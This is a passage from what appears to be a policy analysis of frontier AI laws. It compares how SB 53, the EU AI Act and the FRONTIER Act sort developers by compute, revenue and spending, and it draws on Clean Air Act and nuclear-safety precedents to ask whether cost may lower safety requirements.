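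This is in tension with the rest of the clause, which requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, and to allow for advances in algorithmic efficiency. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary would need to set a lower threshold but would have no power to do so. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to be ready to replace a metric that stops working, but the bill would leave that to Congress.

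### Revenue and spending

California and New York both set the threshold for the stricter tier at $500 million in annual revenue. In California, this means gross revenue from any business in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates. Revenue is a fair measure of a developer's means and a rough measure of how widely people use its products, but a poor measure of the model itself. A supermarket chain with revenue above the threshold would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one frontier model, even as an experiment.

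The calendar-year rule also delays a developer's move into the stricter tier. A frontier developer that earned 300 million dollars last year and earns 4 billion this year remains in the lower tier until January. This delay matters more in AI than in most industries, where companies rarely grow that fast.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies its revenue test to each system instead of the whole company. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system if training it would cost more than 100 million dollars at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. A newly released system has no revenue from the previous year, so developers that replace their models every few months might never meet the test unless regulators treat each new version as a continuation of the old one. The bill doesn't cover systems that a company keeps for its own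 use.

The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending and adds up both over the preceding 36 months, with a fresh calculation on the first day of each month:

- a large frontier developer has had revenue above 50 million dollars and at least 1 billion dollars in AI spending;
- a very large one has had revenue above 5 billion dollars and at least 10 billion dollars in AI spending.

These are three-year totals, so a developer could be "large" with average revenue of 17 million dollars a year and average spending of 334 million. A laboratory that spends 1.2 billion dollars in its first year passes the spending test that same year, and the long window usefully keeps it from failing the test after one quiet year.

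Spending is more closely tied than revenue to the activity that creates the risk, but it is also an imperfect measure. A developer with a clever method may build a dangerous model for little money. The bill counts what a company pays or incurs for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, so spending on safety tests also moves a developer towards the stricter tier. This effect is tiny but undesirable. People could also disagree about how to count payment in kind, such as shares given to a cloud company in exchange for computing.

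A developer's revenue and spending totals depend on which companies are included. The FRONTIER Act includes affiliates, but defines them as entities that control, or are controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. It is probably a drafting error, since such definitions normally cover both direct and indirect control, and a court might well read it more broadly. Congress should still fix it, because the literal reading would leave a very rich parent's revenue and spending out of the totals.

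### Four developers under three regimes

Four hypothetical developers show how much the tests differ. All offer their models in California and the EU, and none belongs to a larger group.

| Developer | Largest model, FLOP | Revenue last year (36 months) | AI spending, 36 months | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 3 × 10^26 | $900 million ($2 billion) | $2.5 billion | Stricter tier | Stricter tier | Large |
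| Giant | 2 × 10^27 | $60 billion ($160 billion) | $90 billion | Stricter tier | Stricter tier | Very large |
| Well-funded laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $4 million ($6 million) | $3 billion | Baseline only | Stricter tier | Baseline only |
| Small open-weight developer | 3.6 × 10^25 | $20 million ($40 million) | $150 million | Not covered | Stricter tier | Not covered |

The rules classify the established firm and the giant much as a legislator would hope. SB 53 and the EU treat them alike, while the FRONTIER Act would exempt the established firm from continuous assessment by a licensed body because its revenue is under $5 billion.

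The laboratory has spent more on AI than the established firm and has a model of the same order of size. But its money comes from investors and isn't revenue, so the laboratory falls outside the stricter tier under both American texts. It needs no safety framework in California, and it would need neither a framework nor an auditor under the FRONTIER Act.

The laboratory could easily stay below the FRONTIER Act's revenue line for a while. A single licence for 50 million dollars would put it over, so it might instead sell the same partner shares for the same sum. California would still treat the laboratory as small even if it sold the licence.

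Who is covered depends on whether a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests or only one. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as Baker Botts describes it, covers developers of very large models that either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than 1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover the laboratory if the laboratory spent 1.5 billion of its 3 billion dollars last year. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so it rightly exempts the supermarket chain with one experimental model but also exempts the laboratory. A test of AI spending alone would cover the laboratory and still exempt the chain. For the middle tier, the revenue condition seems only to exempt laboratories with nothing to sell, whose models may be as dangerous as anyone's.

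Neither American text applies to the small open-weight developer, although anyone can download its model and nobody can recall it. The EU puts it in the same tier as the large developer. The open-source exception doesn't exempt it from that tier, so it can leave only by rebutting the presumption. Either result could be wrong, depending on what the model can do, and none of these tests measures that directly.

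### The economic case for sparing small firms

There is a reasonable economic argument for exempting small firms. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), William Brock and David Evans studied industries in which compliance has economies of scale. Filling in a form or hiring a compliance officer costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so a uniform rule costs the small firm more per unit sold. Harm, however, usually grows with output, so a workshop that produces a tenth as much as a factory causes roughly a tenth of the pollution.

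Suppose compliance costs a firm 3 million dollars a year whatever its size, each unit sold causes 20 cents of harm, and the rule prevents half of that harm. A firm that sells 200 million units a year spends 3 million dollars to prevent 20 million dollars of harm. A firm that sells 2 million units spends the same amount to prevent 200,000 dollars of harm. The break-even point is 30 million units a year (3 million dollars divided by 10 cents), and exempting firms below it leaves society better off.

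Suppose the harm comes from the model itself. A developer's model has a 1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar accident, say because somebody steals the weights, so the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. If the rule prevents half of that, it saves 5 million dollars at a cost of 3 million, however many customers the developer has. Low sales therefore don't justify an exemption, and each exempt developer costs society 2 million dollars a year in expectation.

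Let F be the fixed cost of compliance, r the share of harm that the rule prevents, b the harm per unit, q the number of units, and a the yearly harm that would arise with no sales. The rule is worth having when r(a + bq) is greater than F. The usual case for exempting small firms assumes that a is close to zero. It fails when ra exceeds F, because the rule is then worth having even for a firm that sells nothing.

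Most real AI risk is a mixture of harms that grow with sales and harms that don't. Fraud carried out with a chatbot grows with the number of users, and so, to some extent, does the chance that one of them wants to build a weapon. Theft of weights and loss of control inside the company can happen without any customers. The result also depends on the probability of an accident. With these figures, the break-even chance is 0.6 per cent a year. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the exemption would be right even though harm had nothing to do with sales. Nobody knows the true chance, but the arithmetic does show that low revenue alone can't settle whether the exemption is right.

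Whether developers can afford to comply is a separate concern, but a fairly weak one for those above 10^26 FLOP. Bullock and colleagues noted in 2024 that a training run of that size would cost over 100 million dollars, so a compliance bill of 3 million would add at most 3 per cent. Prices have been falling, so this argument will weaken over time, and it is already much weaker for a company near the EU's 10^23 FLOP line.

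Louis Kaplow argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because nobody regulates them and partly because harmful activity moves to them. If a stricter tier made large developers refuse a dangerous line of work, some of that work could move to a laboratory below the revenue threshold.

### Staying under the line

Some companies stay small to avoid legal duties. French labour law imposes many requirements, including fuller duties towards a works council, only on firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found them bunched just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax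 on labour. In their main model, the loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, falling to 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely.

Some of the bunching may come from misreporting. A 2022 comparison of different official records by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues suggested that some French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees. A regulator can address misreporting with better counting, but that does nothing about a firm that has really stopped hiring.

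American securities law offers a second case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies with a reason to stay under the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. Because these companies gave up investment to avoid an audit, this case is the closest parallel to the audits in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act.

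How much of this carries over to AI depends on the threshold. A laboratory with $480 million in revenue is very unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a safety framework, because growth is worth too much and the largest fine in SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold is easier to avoid, since a laboratory funded by investors can delay its first product.

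The compute threshold looks like the one developers would be most tempted to stay under. A developer could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and make up the difference by using more compute when the model is run, or by training on data written by a bigger model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to have an incentive to do this. They add that regulators would then want to audit training practices in detail, at considerable cost to both sides and with little gain in safety. The leading companies are less likely to stay under the threshold, since they compete by exceeding such thresholds. There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond, because the laws are so new.

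Avoiding the stricter tier isn't always bad. Kaplow finds that a firm's incentive to shrink below an exemption line can be too weak as well as too strong. If smaller models are safer, a developer that keeps its model small to escape the duties has done roughly what the public would want. If it has merely moved the computing from training to use, it escapes the duties even though its model is still as dangerous.

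### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the threshold on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Counting planned spending is a good idea whatever the figure, because it removes the delay that California's revenue test creates.

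Supporters of applying the stricter tier to developers rather than to individual models have two main reasons, one about danger and one about administration. The first is that some of the worst risks don't lie in any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal security. It might also own one highly capable autonomous model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Neither model looks alarming alone, so rules that cover one model at a time could miss what the two can do together.

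Many reporting duties apply to a "new or substantially modified model". This creates an administrative problem, because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, and somebody has to decide when the result is new. Under company-based rules, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs, and nobody would have to make that decision.

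American regulators largely supervise banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve medicines one by one, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan group AI developers with banks, which seems right for a service that a company can alter every week. Open-weight models are more like medicines, because the developer can't change the copies other people have once it has published the weights.

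Critics can object that companies would split their spending among several legal entities to avoid the stricter tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, using common-control tests in banking and the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is convincing if the law is drafted well, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate shows that the drafting may be flawed.

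In 2023, Bommasani warned against setting tiers by company size. That warning applies more strongly to tests based on revenue than to tests based on AI spending, because a firm with a trivial interest in AI doesn't spend a billion dollars a year on it, while an influential young company now may.

The hardest objection for Ball and Ramakrishnan is that company-based rules would miss dangerous models built by developers behind the frontier. If many groups could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but think such rules would still be necessary for the leading companies. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

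This concession means that a law triggered only by company spending has no baseline. Most of the advantages of a spending trigger remain if spending only separates the stricter tier from the baseline, and a compute threshold or something better determines who is covered at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such mixtures a sensible intermediate step, though they ultimately prefer a purer version. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are already mixtures, and many of their stricter duties, such as those on internal governance, concern the company more than any one model.

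### Would a 10^25 line reach start-ups?

On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", attacked the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

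The quarrel had begun a year earlier. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. Both men claimed to want to protect small companies, and the disagreement in 2026 was about whether this particular threshold would do so.

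Sacks has a point about the number. A threshold that GPT-4 crossed in 2023 doesn't mark the frontier in 2026, and the forecast of 100 to 300 models above it by the end of 2028 suggests that many more companies will cross it. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because the great majority of start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one this large.

But the compute threshold may not be the only condition. Anthropic's June framework also required 500 million dollars in AI revenue or 1 billion in research spending. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a company spokesperson described the draft as aligned with that framework. If the bill includes the size test, a start-up with 80 million dollars in revenue and 100 million in research spending could train a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations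 under the bill. Sacks's complaint would then apply to companies too large to be called start-ups. If the drafters left the size test out, he would be largely right. The draft is private, so the public can't yet check whether it includes the test.

His worry is stronger when applied to fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model with a little extra training. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute includes both the original training run and later modifications. On a literal reading, a small company that spent $50,000 adapting someone else's open-weight model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP might count as having trained a frontier model, which would make it a frontier developer. A court would probably resist that conclusion, but a cautious lawyer would have to mention it.

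The final version of SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned model separately only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A similar minimum for modified models in the American texts would protect far more start-ups than raising the main threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, without exempting anyone who had trained a large model from scratch.

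## Whether cost may lower a requirement

After sorting developers into tiers, a legislature must still decide how strict each tier's requirements should be and whether cost may influence that choice. If it wants outside testing of frontier models, for example, it can require a test that costs 200,000 dollars or one that costs 20 million. If the legislature may consider cost, it can lower the requirement for every developer in the tier. Excusing one developer that can't pay would be a variance, which is a separate decision.

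Under American rules for toxic air pollution and nuclear reactors, regulators can't consider cost when setting the minimum requirement, only when deciding whether to require more. Air regulators calculate the minimum from what the cleanest plants already achieve, while nuclear regulators have to judge how much safety is enough.

### What the cleanest plants achieve

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts polluting plants into categories and sets emission standards for each. The standards must require the greatest reduction the agency finds achievable, "taking into consideration the cost". With this phrase alone, an industry could argue that the cleanest equipment is too expensive to require.

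The Act limits that argument with a minimum that the EPA may not go below:

- for existing plants in a category of 30 or more, the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent;
- for existing plants in a smaller category, the average achieved by the best five;
- for new plants, the level of the single best-controlled similar plant.

Cost plays no part in these formulas. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read them this way in *National Lime Association v. EPA* (2000) and *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001). The EPA first works out the minimum and only then considers whether a stricter standard is worth its cost. In the cement case, the agency argued that every plant using the chosen technology must be able to meet the minimum. The court disagreed because the Act bases the minimum on what the best performers actually achieve. In a category of 200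 plants, the minimum is based on the best 24, and the other 176 must meet it even if that is expensive.

Under the formula, the EPA also does not have to prove how much harm each plant does. McCubbin (2006), in *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, explains why Congress came to prefer this approach. Before 1972, water regulators could act against a polluter only by showing that it had caused a breach of a health-based standard, and they brought very few cases. AI regulators would face a similar problem if they had to prove how likely a particular model was to cause a catastrophe.

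A minimum set by comparing plants is weak if even the best five are dirty, so the Act adds a safety test. Within eight years of setting a standard, the EPA must tighten it if public health still lacks "an ample margin of safety". For substances that may cause cancer, the agency must set a further standard if the most exposed person's added lifetime risk remains at one in a million or more.

The minimum also doesn't always apply to smaller sources of pollution. For these, the EPA may choose to require only "generally available" control methods instead of applying the best-performer formula.

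### Six AI developers under the same formula

Suppose outside testers try 1,000 times to get help with a biological weapon from each of six developers' models. A developer's score is the percentage of attempts that its safeguards block. Because there are fewer than 30 developers, the minimum is the average of the five highest scores, which is (99 + 97 + 95 + 90 + 79) ÷ 5 = 92.

| Developer | Attempts blocked | Shortfall under a single minimum of 92% | Shortfall if A, B and C form their own class |
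|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | None | None |
| B | 97% | None | None |
| C | 95% | None | 2 points |
| D | 90% | 2 points | None |
| E | 79% | 13 points | None |
| F | 60% | 32 points | 16.3 points |

The rule helps here, since D, E and F all have to improve and can't use cost as an excuse. But "the best five" leaves out only F, so the minimum isn't far above the average of all six, which is 86.7. With five developers or fewer, that group would include the whole industry. The 12 per cent rule would be far stricter, because 12 per cent of six is less than one developer, and A's score of 99 would presumably become the minimum for everyone.

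The minimum is also unstable when there are few developers. If E left the market, F would join the best five and the minimum would fall from 92 to 88.2, even though no developer had changed its safeguards.

The last column of the table shows how tiers can weaken a minimum that ignores cost. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA distinguish among "classes, types, and sizes" of plants. If an AI regulator used a similar power to put A, B and C in one class and the smaller developers in another, each class would have its own average. The minimum would rise to 97 for the larger developers but fall to 76.3 for the smaller ones. D and E could then stop work on their safeguards, and F would have to improve by only half as much. The regulator would have followed the formula exactly without mentioning compliance costs, and developers would lobby over how the classes are defined instead of how strict the standard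 is.

Developers would also have reasons to avoid doing too well. If E improved from 79 to 89 before the regulator took its measurements, the minimum would rise to 94. E would have gained ten points at its own expense and still be five short. If it had waited until after the measurements, it would have needed to reach only 92.

A, by contrast, is already above the minimum for existing models, so a higher score costs it nothing there and may force its rivals to spend money. But the rule for new plants should worry A. AI developers release models every few months, and if each release counted as new, it would have to match the best score so far. A's next model would then have to block 99 per cent of attempts because A's current one does. If A had stopped at 97, B's score, the target would be 97. A can't be sure of reaching 99 again, because a more capable model may be harder to protect.

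With only six companies, it is easy to coordinate on holding scores down. If A, B and C all held their scores to 90, the minimum would fall to 87.8. Antitrust law would forbid an agreement to do this, but developers might be able to coordinate without one by reading each other's published test results.

For categories of 30 or more plants, the Clean Air Act bases the standard on a group that excludes any plant that first reached the most demanding emission rate within 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final one, whichever is later. This gives the first plants to reach that rate some time before their results bind everyone. The best-five rule has no such delay. An AI law could add one, but 30 months would cover several generations of models, so the standard would always be badly out of date.

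None of these figures shows that blocking 92 per cent of attacks is safe. An attacker who tries a hundred times would expect to get through eight times. An AI law that used the formula would therefore need something like the Clean Air Act's later health test, much sooner than eight years after the first standard.

### Adequate protection in nuclear safety

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. This standard doesn't depend on what other plants do, so if every reactor in the country fell short, all of them would have to improve or close.

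The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It concerned backfitting, or requiring a plant that already has a licence to change its design, equipment or procedures. The NRC's first backfitting rule, from 1970, let it order changes that would add substantial protection. By the end of the 1970s, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had found that the rule hadn't made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. Others complained that the agency ordered expensive changes with little thought for whether they were necessary.

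In 1985 the NRC added a cost test, under which a change had to increase safety substantially and the increase had to justify the expense. The rule exempted changes needed to prevent "undue risk", the agency's other term for inadequate protection. But the NRC said the test would still apply whenever the agency revised its view of what counted as undue risk. So cost could keep the NRC from raising the standard, even though a plant couldn't cite cost as a reason for not meeting it.

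The court struck the rule down. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then enforce that level against each plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, so the NRC may also require further improvements, and it may weigh the costs of those as strictly as it likes. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, agreed about the further improvements but declined to join the discussion of adequate protection, because he thought the parties didn't disagree about it.

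The NRC issued a new rule in 1988. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the cost test doesn't apply when the agency defines adequate protection, when a plant needs a change to provide it, or when a plant is breaking an existing rule or the terms of its licence. The agency must always order a change that adequate protection requires. Changes outside these three cases must pass the cost test. The NRC's staff guidelines divide backfits in the same way.

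Suppose a backup pump costs 30 million dollars and halves the yearly chance of a 10-billion-dollar accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It saves an expected 500,000 dollars a year, or 10 million over twenty years, so it fails the cost test. But the owner still has to install it if the NRC finds that the plant doesn't provide adequate protection without it, and no numerical threshold defines adequate protection.

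The Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that brought both cases, argued in the second that the rule needed objective criteria for telling the two kinds of change apart. The court upheld the rule. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), it found that the NRC had responded to the weaknesses of the 1985 version. The group could still challenge particular decisions later. That approach is reasonable for a rule nobody has applied yet, but the group had identified a real problem. Under the 1986 staff procedures, which the court struck down along with the first rule, a plant's owner could appeal a finding that a change was exempt from the cost test, but the public couldn't comment at any stage. Under procedures like these, the pressure over how to classify changes comes mostly from owners.

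Cost can also influence how a plant meets the standard. A footnote to the 1985 rule allowed the NRC to consider cost when choosing among several measures that would each prevent undue risk. This use of cost is much less worrying because it doesn't change the level of protection. An AI developer could likewise choose the cheaper of two security systems if both would stop the same thieves.

### The nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

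In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. NRC rules set numerical limits on radiation exposure and also require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a standard that takes cost into account. As part of that revision, the agency proposed on 1 July 2026 to delete the ALARA language and leave the specific limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thinks the proposal could save plant owners a meaningful amount of money. The NRC took comments until 31 August.

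The NRC proposed to drop the requirement that already allowed for cost and to keep the fixed limits. This is weak evidence that a fixed minimum is harder to remove than a requirement that allows for cost. The executive order also directed the NRC to reconsider the scientific model behind the limits, and a later rule could still raise them.

Power Magazine reports that a second proposal from the same day combines 17 changes to reactor licensing, oversight and siting. In the NRC's announcement, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's rules had not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs. No agency rule can make cost relevant to adequate protection while the 1987 ruling stands. But the NRC still decides what adequate protection requires, and it could lower that standard without mentioning cost.

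In June 2026 the NRC proposed new rules on protecting nuclear plants against terrorist attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) claims that the rules' clear objective is to save reactor owners money. That is an opponent's reading of the agency's motives, and it would be hard to prove from the rules' text.

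A standard can also weaken in practice while its wording stays the same. In October 2026 the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the executive order, which lets applicants for commercial licences reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that some commenters feared lower safety standards, and that the agency added a subsection confirming that the standards would not change. The article also reports that the White House's budget plan would cut nearly 200 full-time NRC staff. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), new rules set strict deadlines for finishing contested licensing hearings in proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. Fewer reviewers with less time may well miss violations of an unchanged standard.

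### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, reverses the nuclear arrangement. Its lowest tier has no test of adequate safety. In its highest tier, which covers very large developers, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

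The FRONTIER Act's definition compares only a model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of 40 billion dollars a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars a year, so the model passes. A safeguard that halved the risk for 100 million dollars a year would prevent 5 billion dollars of expected damage, fifty times its cost, but the definition wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test, such as the one in the backfit rule, would favour the safeguard because it compares the added safety from each measure with its cost. The definition is therefore weaker than cost-benefit analysis as regulators usually practise it, although the Under Secretary's rules on assessments could add a test of individual safeguards.

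A second model with the same risk but only 8 billion dollars in benefits would fail. Its developer would have to make it safer, while the first developer could leave an equally dangerous model unchanged. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, rejected this reasoning in 1973, writing that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". The D.C. Circuit quoted the decision with approval.

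The definition doesn't specify whether the developer's profits count as benefits or what to compare the model with, and these choices could decide the result. If users could get nearly the same help from a rival's model, the new one adds little benefit, but all of its risk may be additional. A sceptical assessor would count only the added benefit, while a developer would naturally count everything its users gain.

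The licensed verification bodies would have to make these estimates. The bill requires them to submit their metrics and methods for approval. It provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise on licensing, but not for similar panels on benefits. Judging what a general-purpose model is worth to the economy takes different skills from testing whether it helps with weapons, and few organisations are likely to have both.

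Colburn (2017), in *Technology-Based*, defends a more modest use of cost. When regulators ask whether a pollution control technology is affordable, they estimate what it will cost the industry, and he argues that this is more likely to be useful than a full balancing of costs and benefits. The same seems true for AI, because regulators can find out whether a company with 60 billion dollars in revenue can afford a second security team, but for now they can only guess at the yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack.

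The bill's approach still has some merit. Ignoring benefits would mean holding a model that speeds up vaccine research to the same standard as one that writes advertisements. Some benefits also prevent harm, as when a model finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The test can also be strict. If a model had a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. At an assumed value of 10 million dollars a life, that comes to 100 billion dollars a year, and the 40-billion-dollar model would fail.

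These are good reasons for a legislature to consider benefits when it decides how cautious to be about AI in general, but weaker reasons for letting each developer's risk allowance grow with its success. The bill avoids this problem in the middle tier, because the clause that instructs the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks mentions neither cost nor benefit. The Under Secretary could therefore set those requirements based on safety alone.

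### Feasibility without a ceiling

In August 2026 ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed a federal law under which regulators would set binding minimum standards for safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. Regulators would draw on developers' published commitments, the government's own technical analysis, independent research and inspection findings. Under the proposal, "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". ARI rejects setting the minimum by averaging what the industry already does.

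For the six developers, the Clean Air Act's formula would set the minimum at 92 per cent and leave any higher requirement subject to cost. Under ARI's rule, a regulator could require every developer to block 99 per cent, as A does. If that still let too many attackers through, the regulator could require a level that no developer had yet reached.

But ARI's approach has no formula to prevent a weak standard. The EPA can't set a standard below the average of the best plants, whereas ARI's regulator could decide that 85 per cent is adequate for its first standard. ARI would forbid later standards from offering less protection, but that helps little if the first one is poor. A law could combine the two approaches by using the best performers' average as a minimum and letting the regulator demand more on safety grounds.

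ARI wants developers to be able to raise the next minimum by demonstrating stronger measures. Developer A would then have the same reason as before to hold back, since its own next model would have to meet the higher standard. ARI in effect addresses this by having government examiners inspect what developers do inside the company and use their findings to inform the next standards. This would make it hard for a developer to hide a better method from the regulator, though it could still decide not to look for one.

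ARI also makes cost easier to ignore by covering few companies. Its duties would apply only to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least 100 million dollars on training in the past year. Companies of that size can afford a safety team, so their main cost would be delay. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the disagreement. A company with 20 billion dollars in yearly revenue takes in about 385 million a week, so delaying a launch over such a dispute could easily cost it more than years of paperwork.

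### Estimates of what AI laws cost

The best-known cost estimates for an AI law concern a different part of the EU's AI Act, its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to 400,000 euros. Much of the difference came from whether the company already had a quality-management system or had to build one.

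Both estimates predate the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so neither shows what a frontier developer would pay. Stanford CRFM's 2023 ratings do cover such models but give no cost figures. The two European estimates are more useful as a warning against letting cost set the minimum, because a regulator would have had to choose between figures about thirty times apart, each defensible on its own assumptions.

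Forecasts also tend to overestimate the cost of regulations. Colburn cites a 2000 study by Winston Harrington and colleagues, which compared the forecast and actual costs of regulations. Overestimates were much more common than underestimates, mostly because the forecasts ignored innovation. Once a rule applies, companies look for cheaper ways to comply. Much the same could happen with AI testing if developers automate it. But more capable models may also need longer tests and tighter security, so the pattern from older industries may not hold.

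### The case for a minimum that ignores cost, and against it

The nuclear industry's supporters think the NRC shows what happens when a safety regulator pays too little attention to cost. Danish, Stein and Libus argue in *Will Risk Aversion at the NRC Avert the Energy Transition?* (2024) that the agency tries to eliminate even remote risks and gives no credit for the clean power that new reactors would supply. Two of them work at a law firm, and the third directs a nuclear innovation programme at the Breakthrough Institute. They point out that in 1995 the EPA found radiation doses from reactors to be at least ten times lower than it would itself have allowed under section 112.

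The comparison doesn't show that the minimum is too strict. Low doses may result from the ALARA requirement, which goes beyond the fixed limits and allows for cost. The figure also concerns radiation that reactors release, so it is weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. Danish and colleagues acknowledge that the two agencies' measures aren't always directly comparable. Their more general point holds despite these objections. If excessive caution keeps a safer technology off the market, people remain exposed to the dangers of the older one, and a regulator allowed to consider only the new plant won't count those dangers. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by holding back a model that would improve cyber defence.

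A minimum that officials must set without considering cost can also end up too low. They know that a strict definition of adequate protection could close plants, so they may declare a lower level adequate without mentioning cost. McCubbin found something similar in her review of more than 100 EPA regulations on air and water. The agency claimed that health risks played no part in its technology-based standards, but it regularly used data on the pollutants' toxicity to decide whether controls were worth their cost. Because the agency didn't disclose this, neither the public nor the courts could check its reasoning. McCubbin wants Congress to make the EPA weigh costs and benefits openly.

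Openness about cost would help with requirements above the minimum, where regulators may already consider it. Considering cost when setting the minimum is riskier, because companies know the most about what compliance costs and have an incentive to estimate high, while the people who would benefit from a stricter rule are scattered and mostly unaware of it. The NRC's 1985 rule would have let the industry argue that compliance was too expensive each time the agency considered raising the standard. The imbalance is worse for AI because nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a catastrophe that an audit might prevent, although a company can calculate the cost of the audit.

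The order of decisions therefore matters, because a regulator that must first publish the level of protection it considers adequate, with its reasons, can less easily adjust that level after seeing the cost estimates. The regulator may still be too lenient or too cautious, but critics will have a stated safety judgement to challenge. AI regulators could adopt this order now for safeguards they know how to test, such as protection of model weights against theft. For dangers such as loss of control, they would first have to define adequate protection, which may not yet be scientifically possible.

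## Whether requirements should follow a model's capabilities

A legislature must decide which models a safety requirement applies to. Current American law draws the line by revenue and training compute, which are proxies for danger. A legislature could instead base the required safeguards on tests of what each model can do. The large AI companies already organise their own safety frameworks this way, so their experience provides some evidence for judging the idea.

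### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

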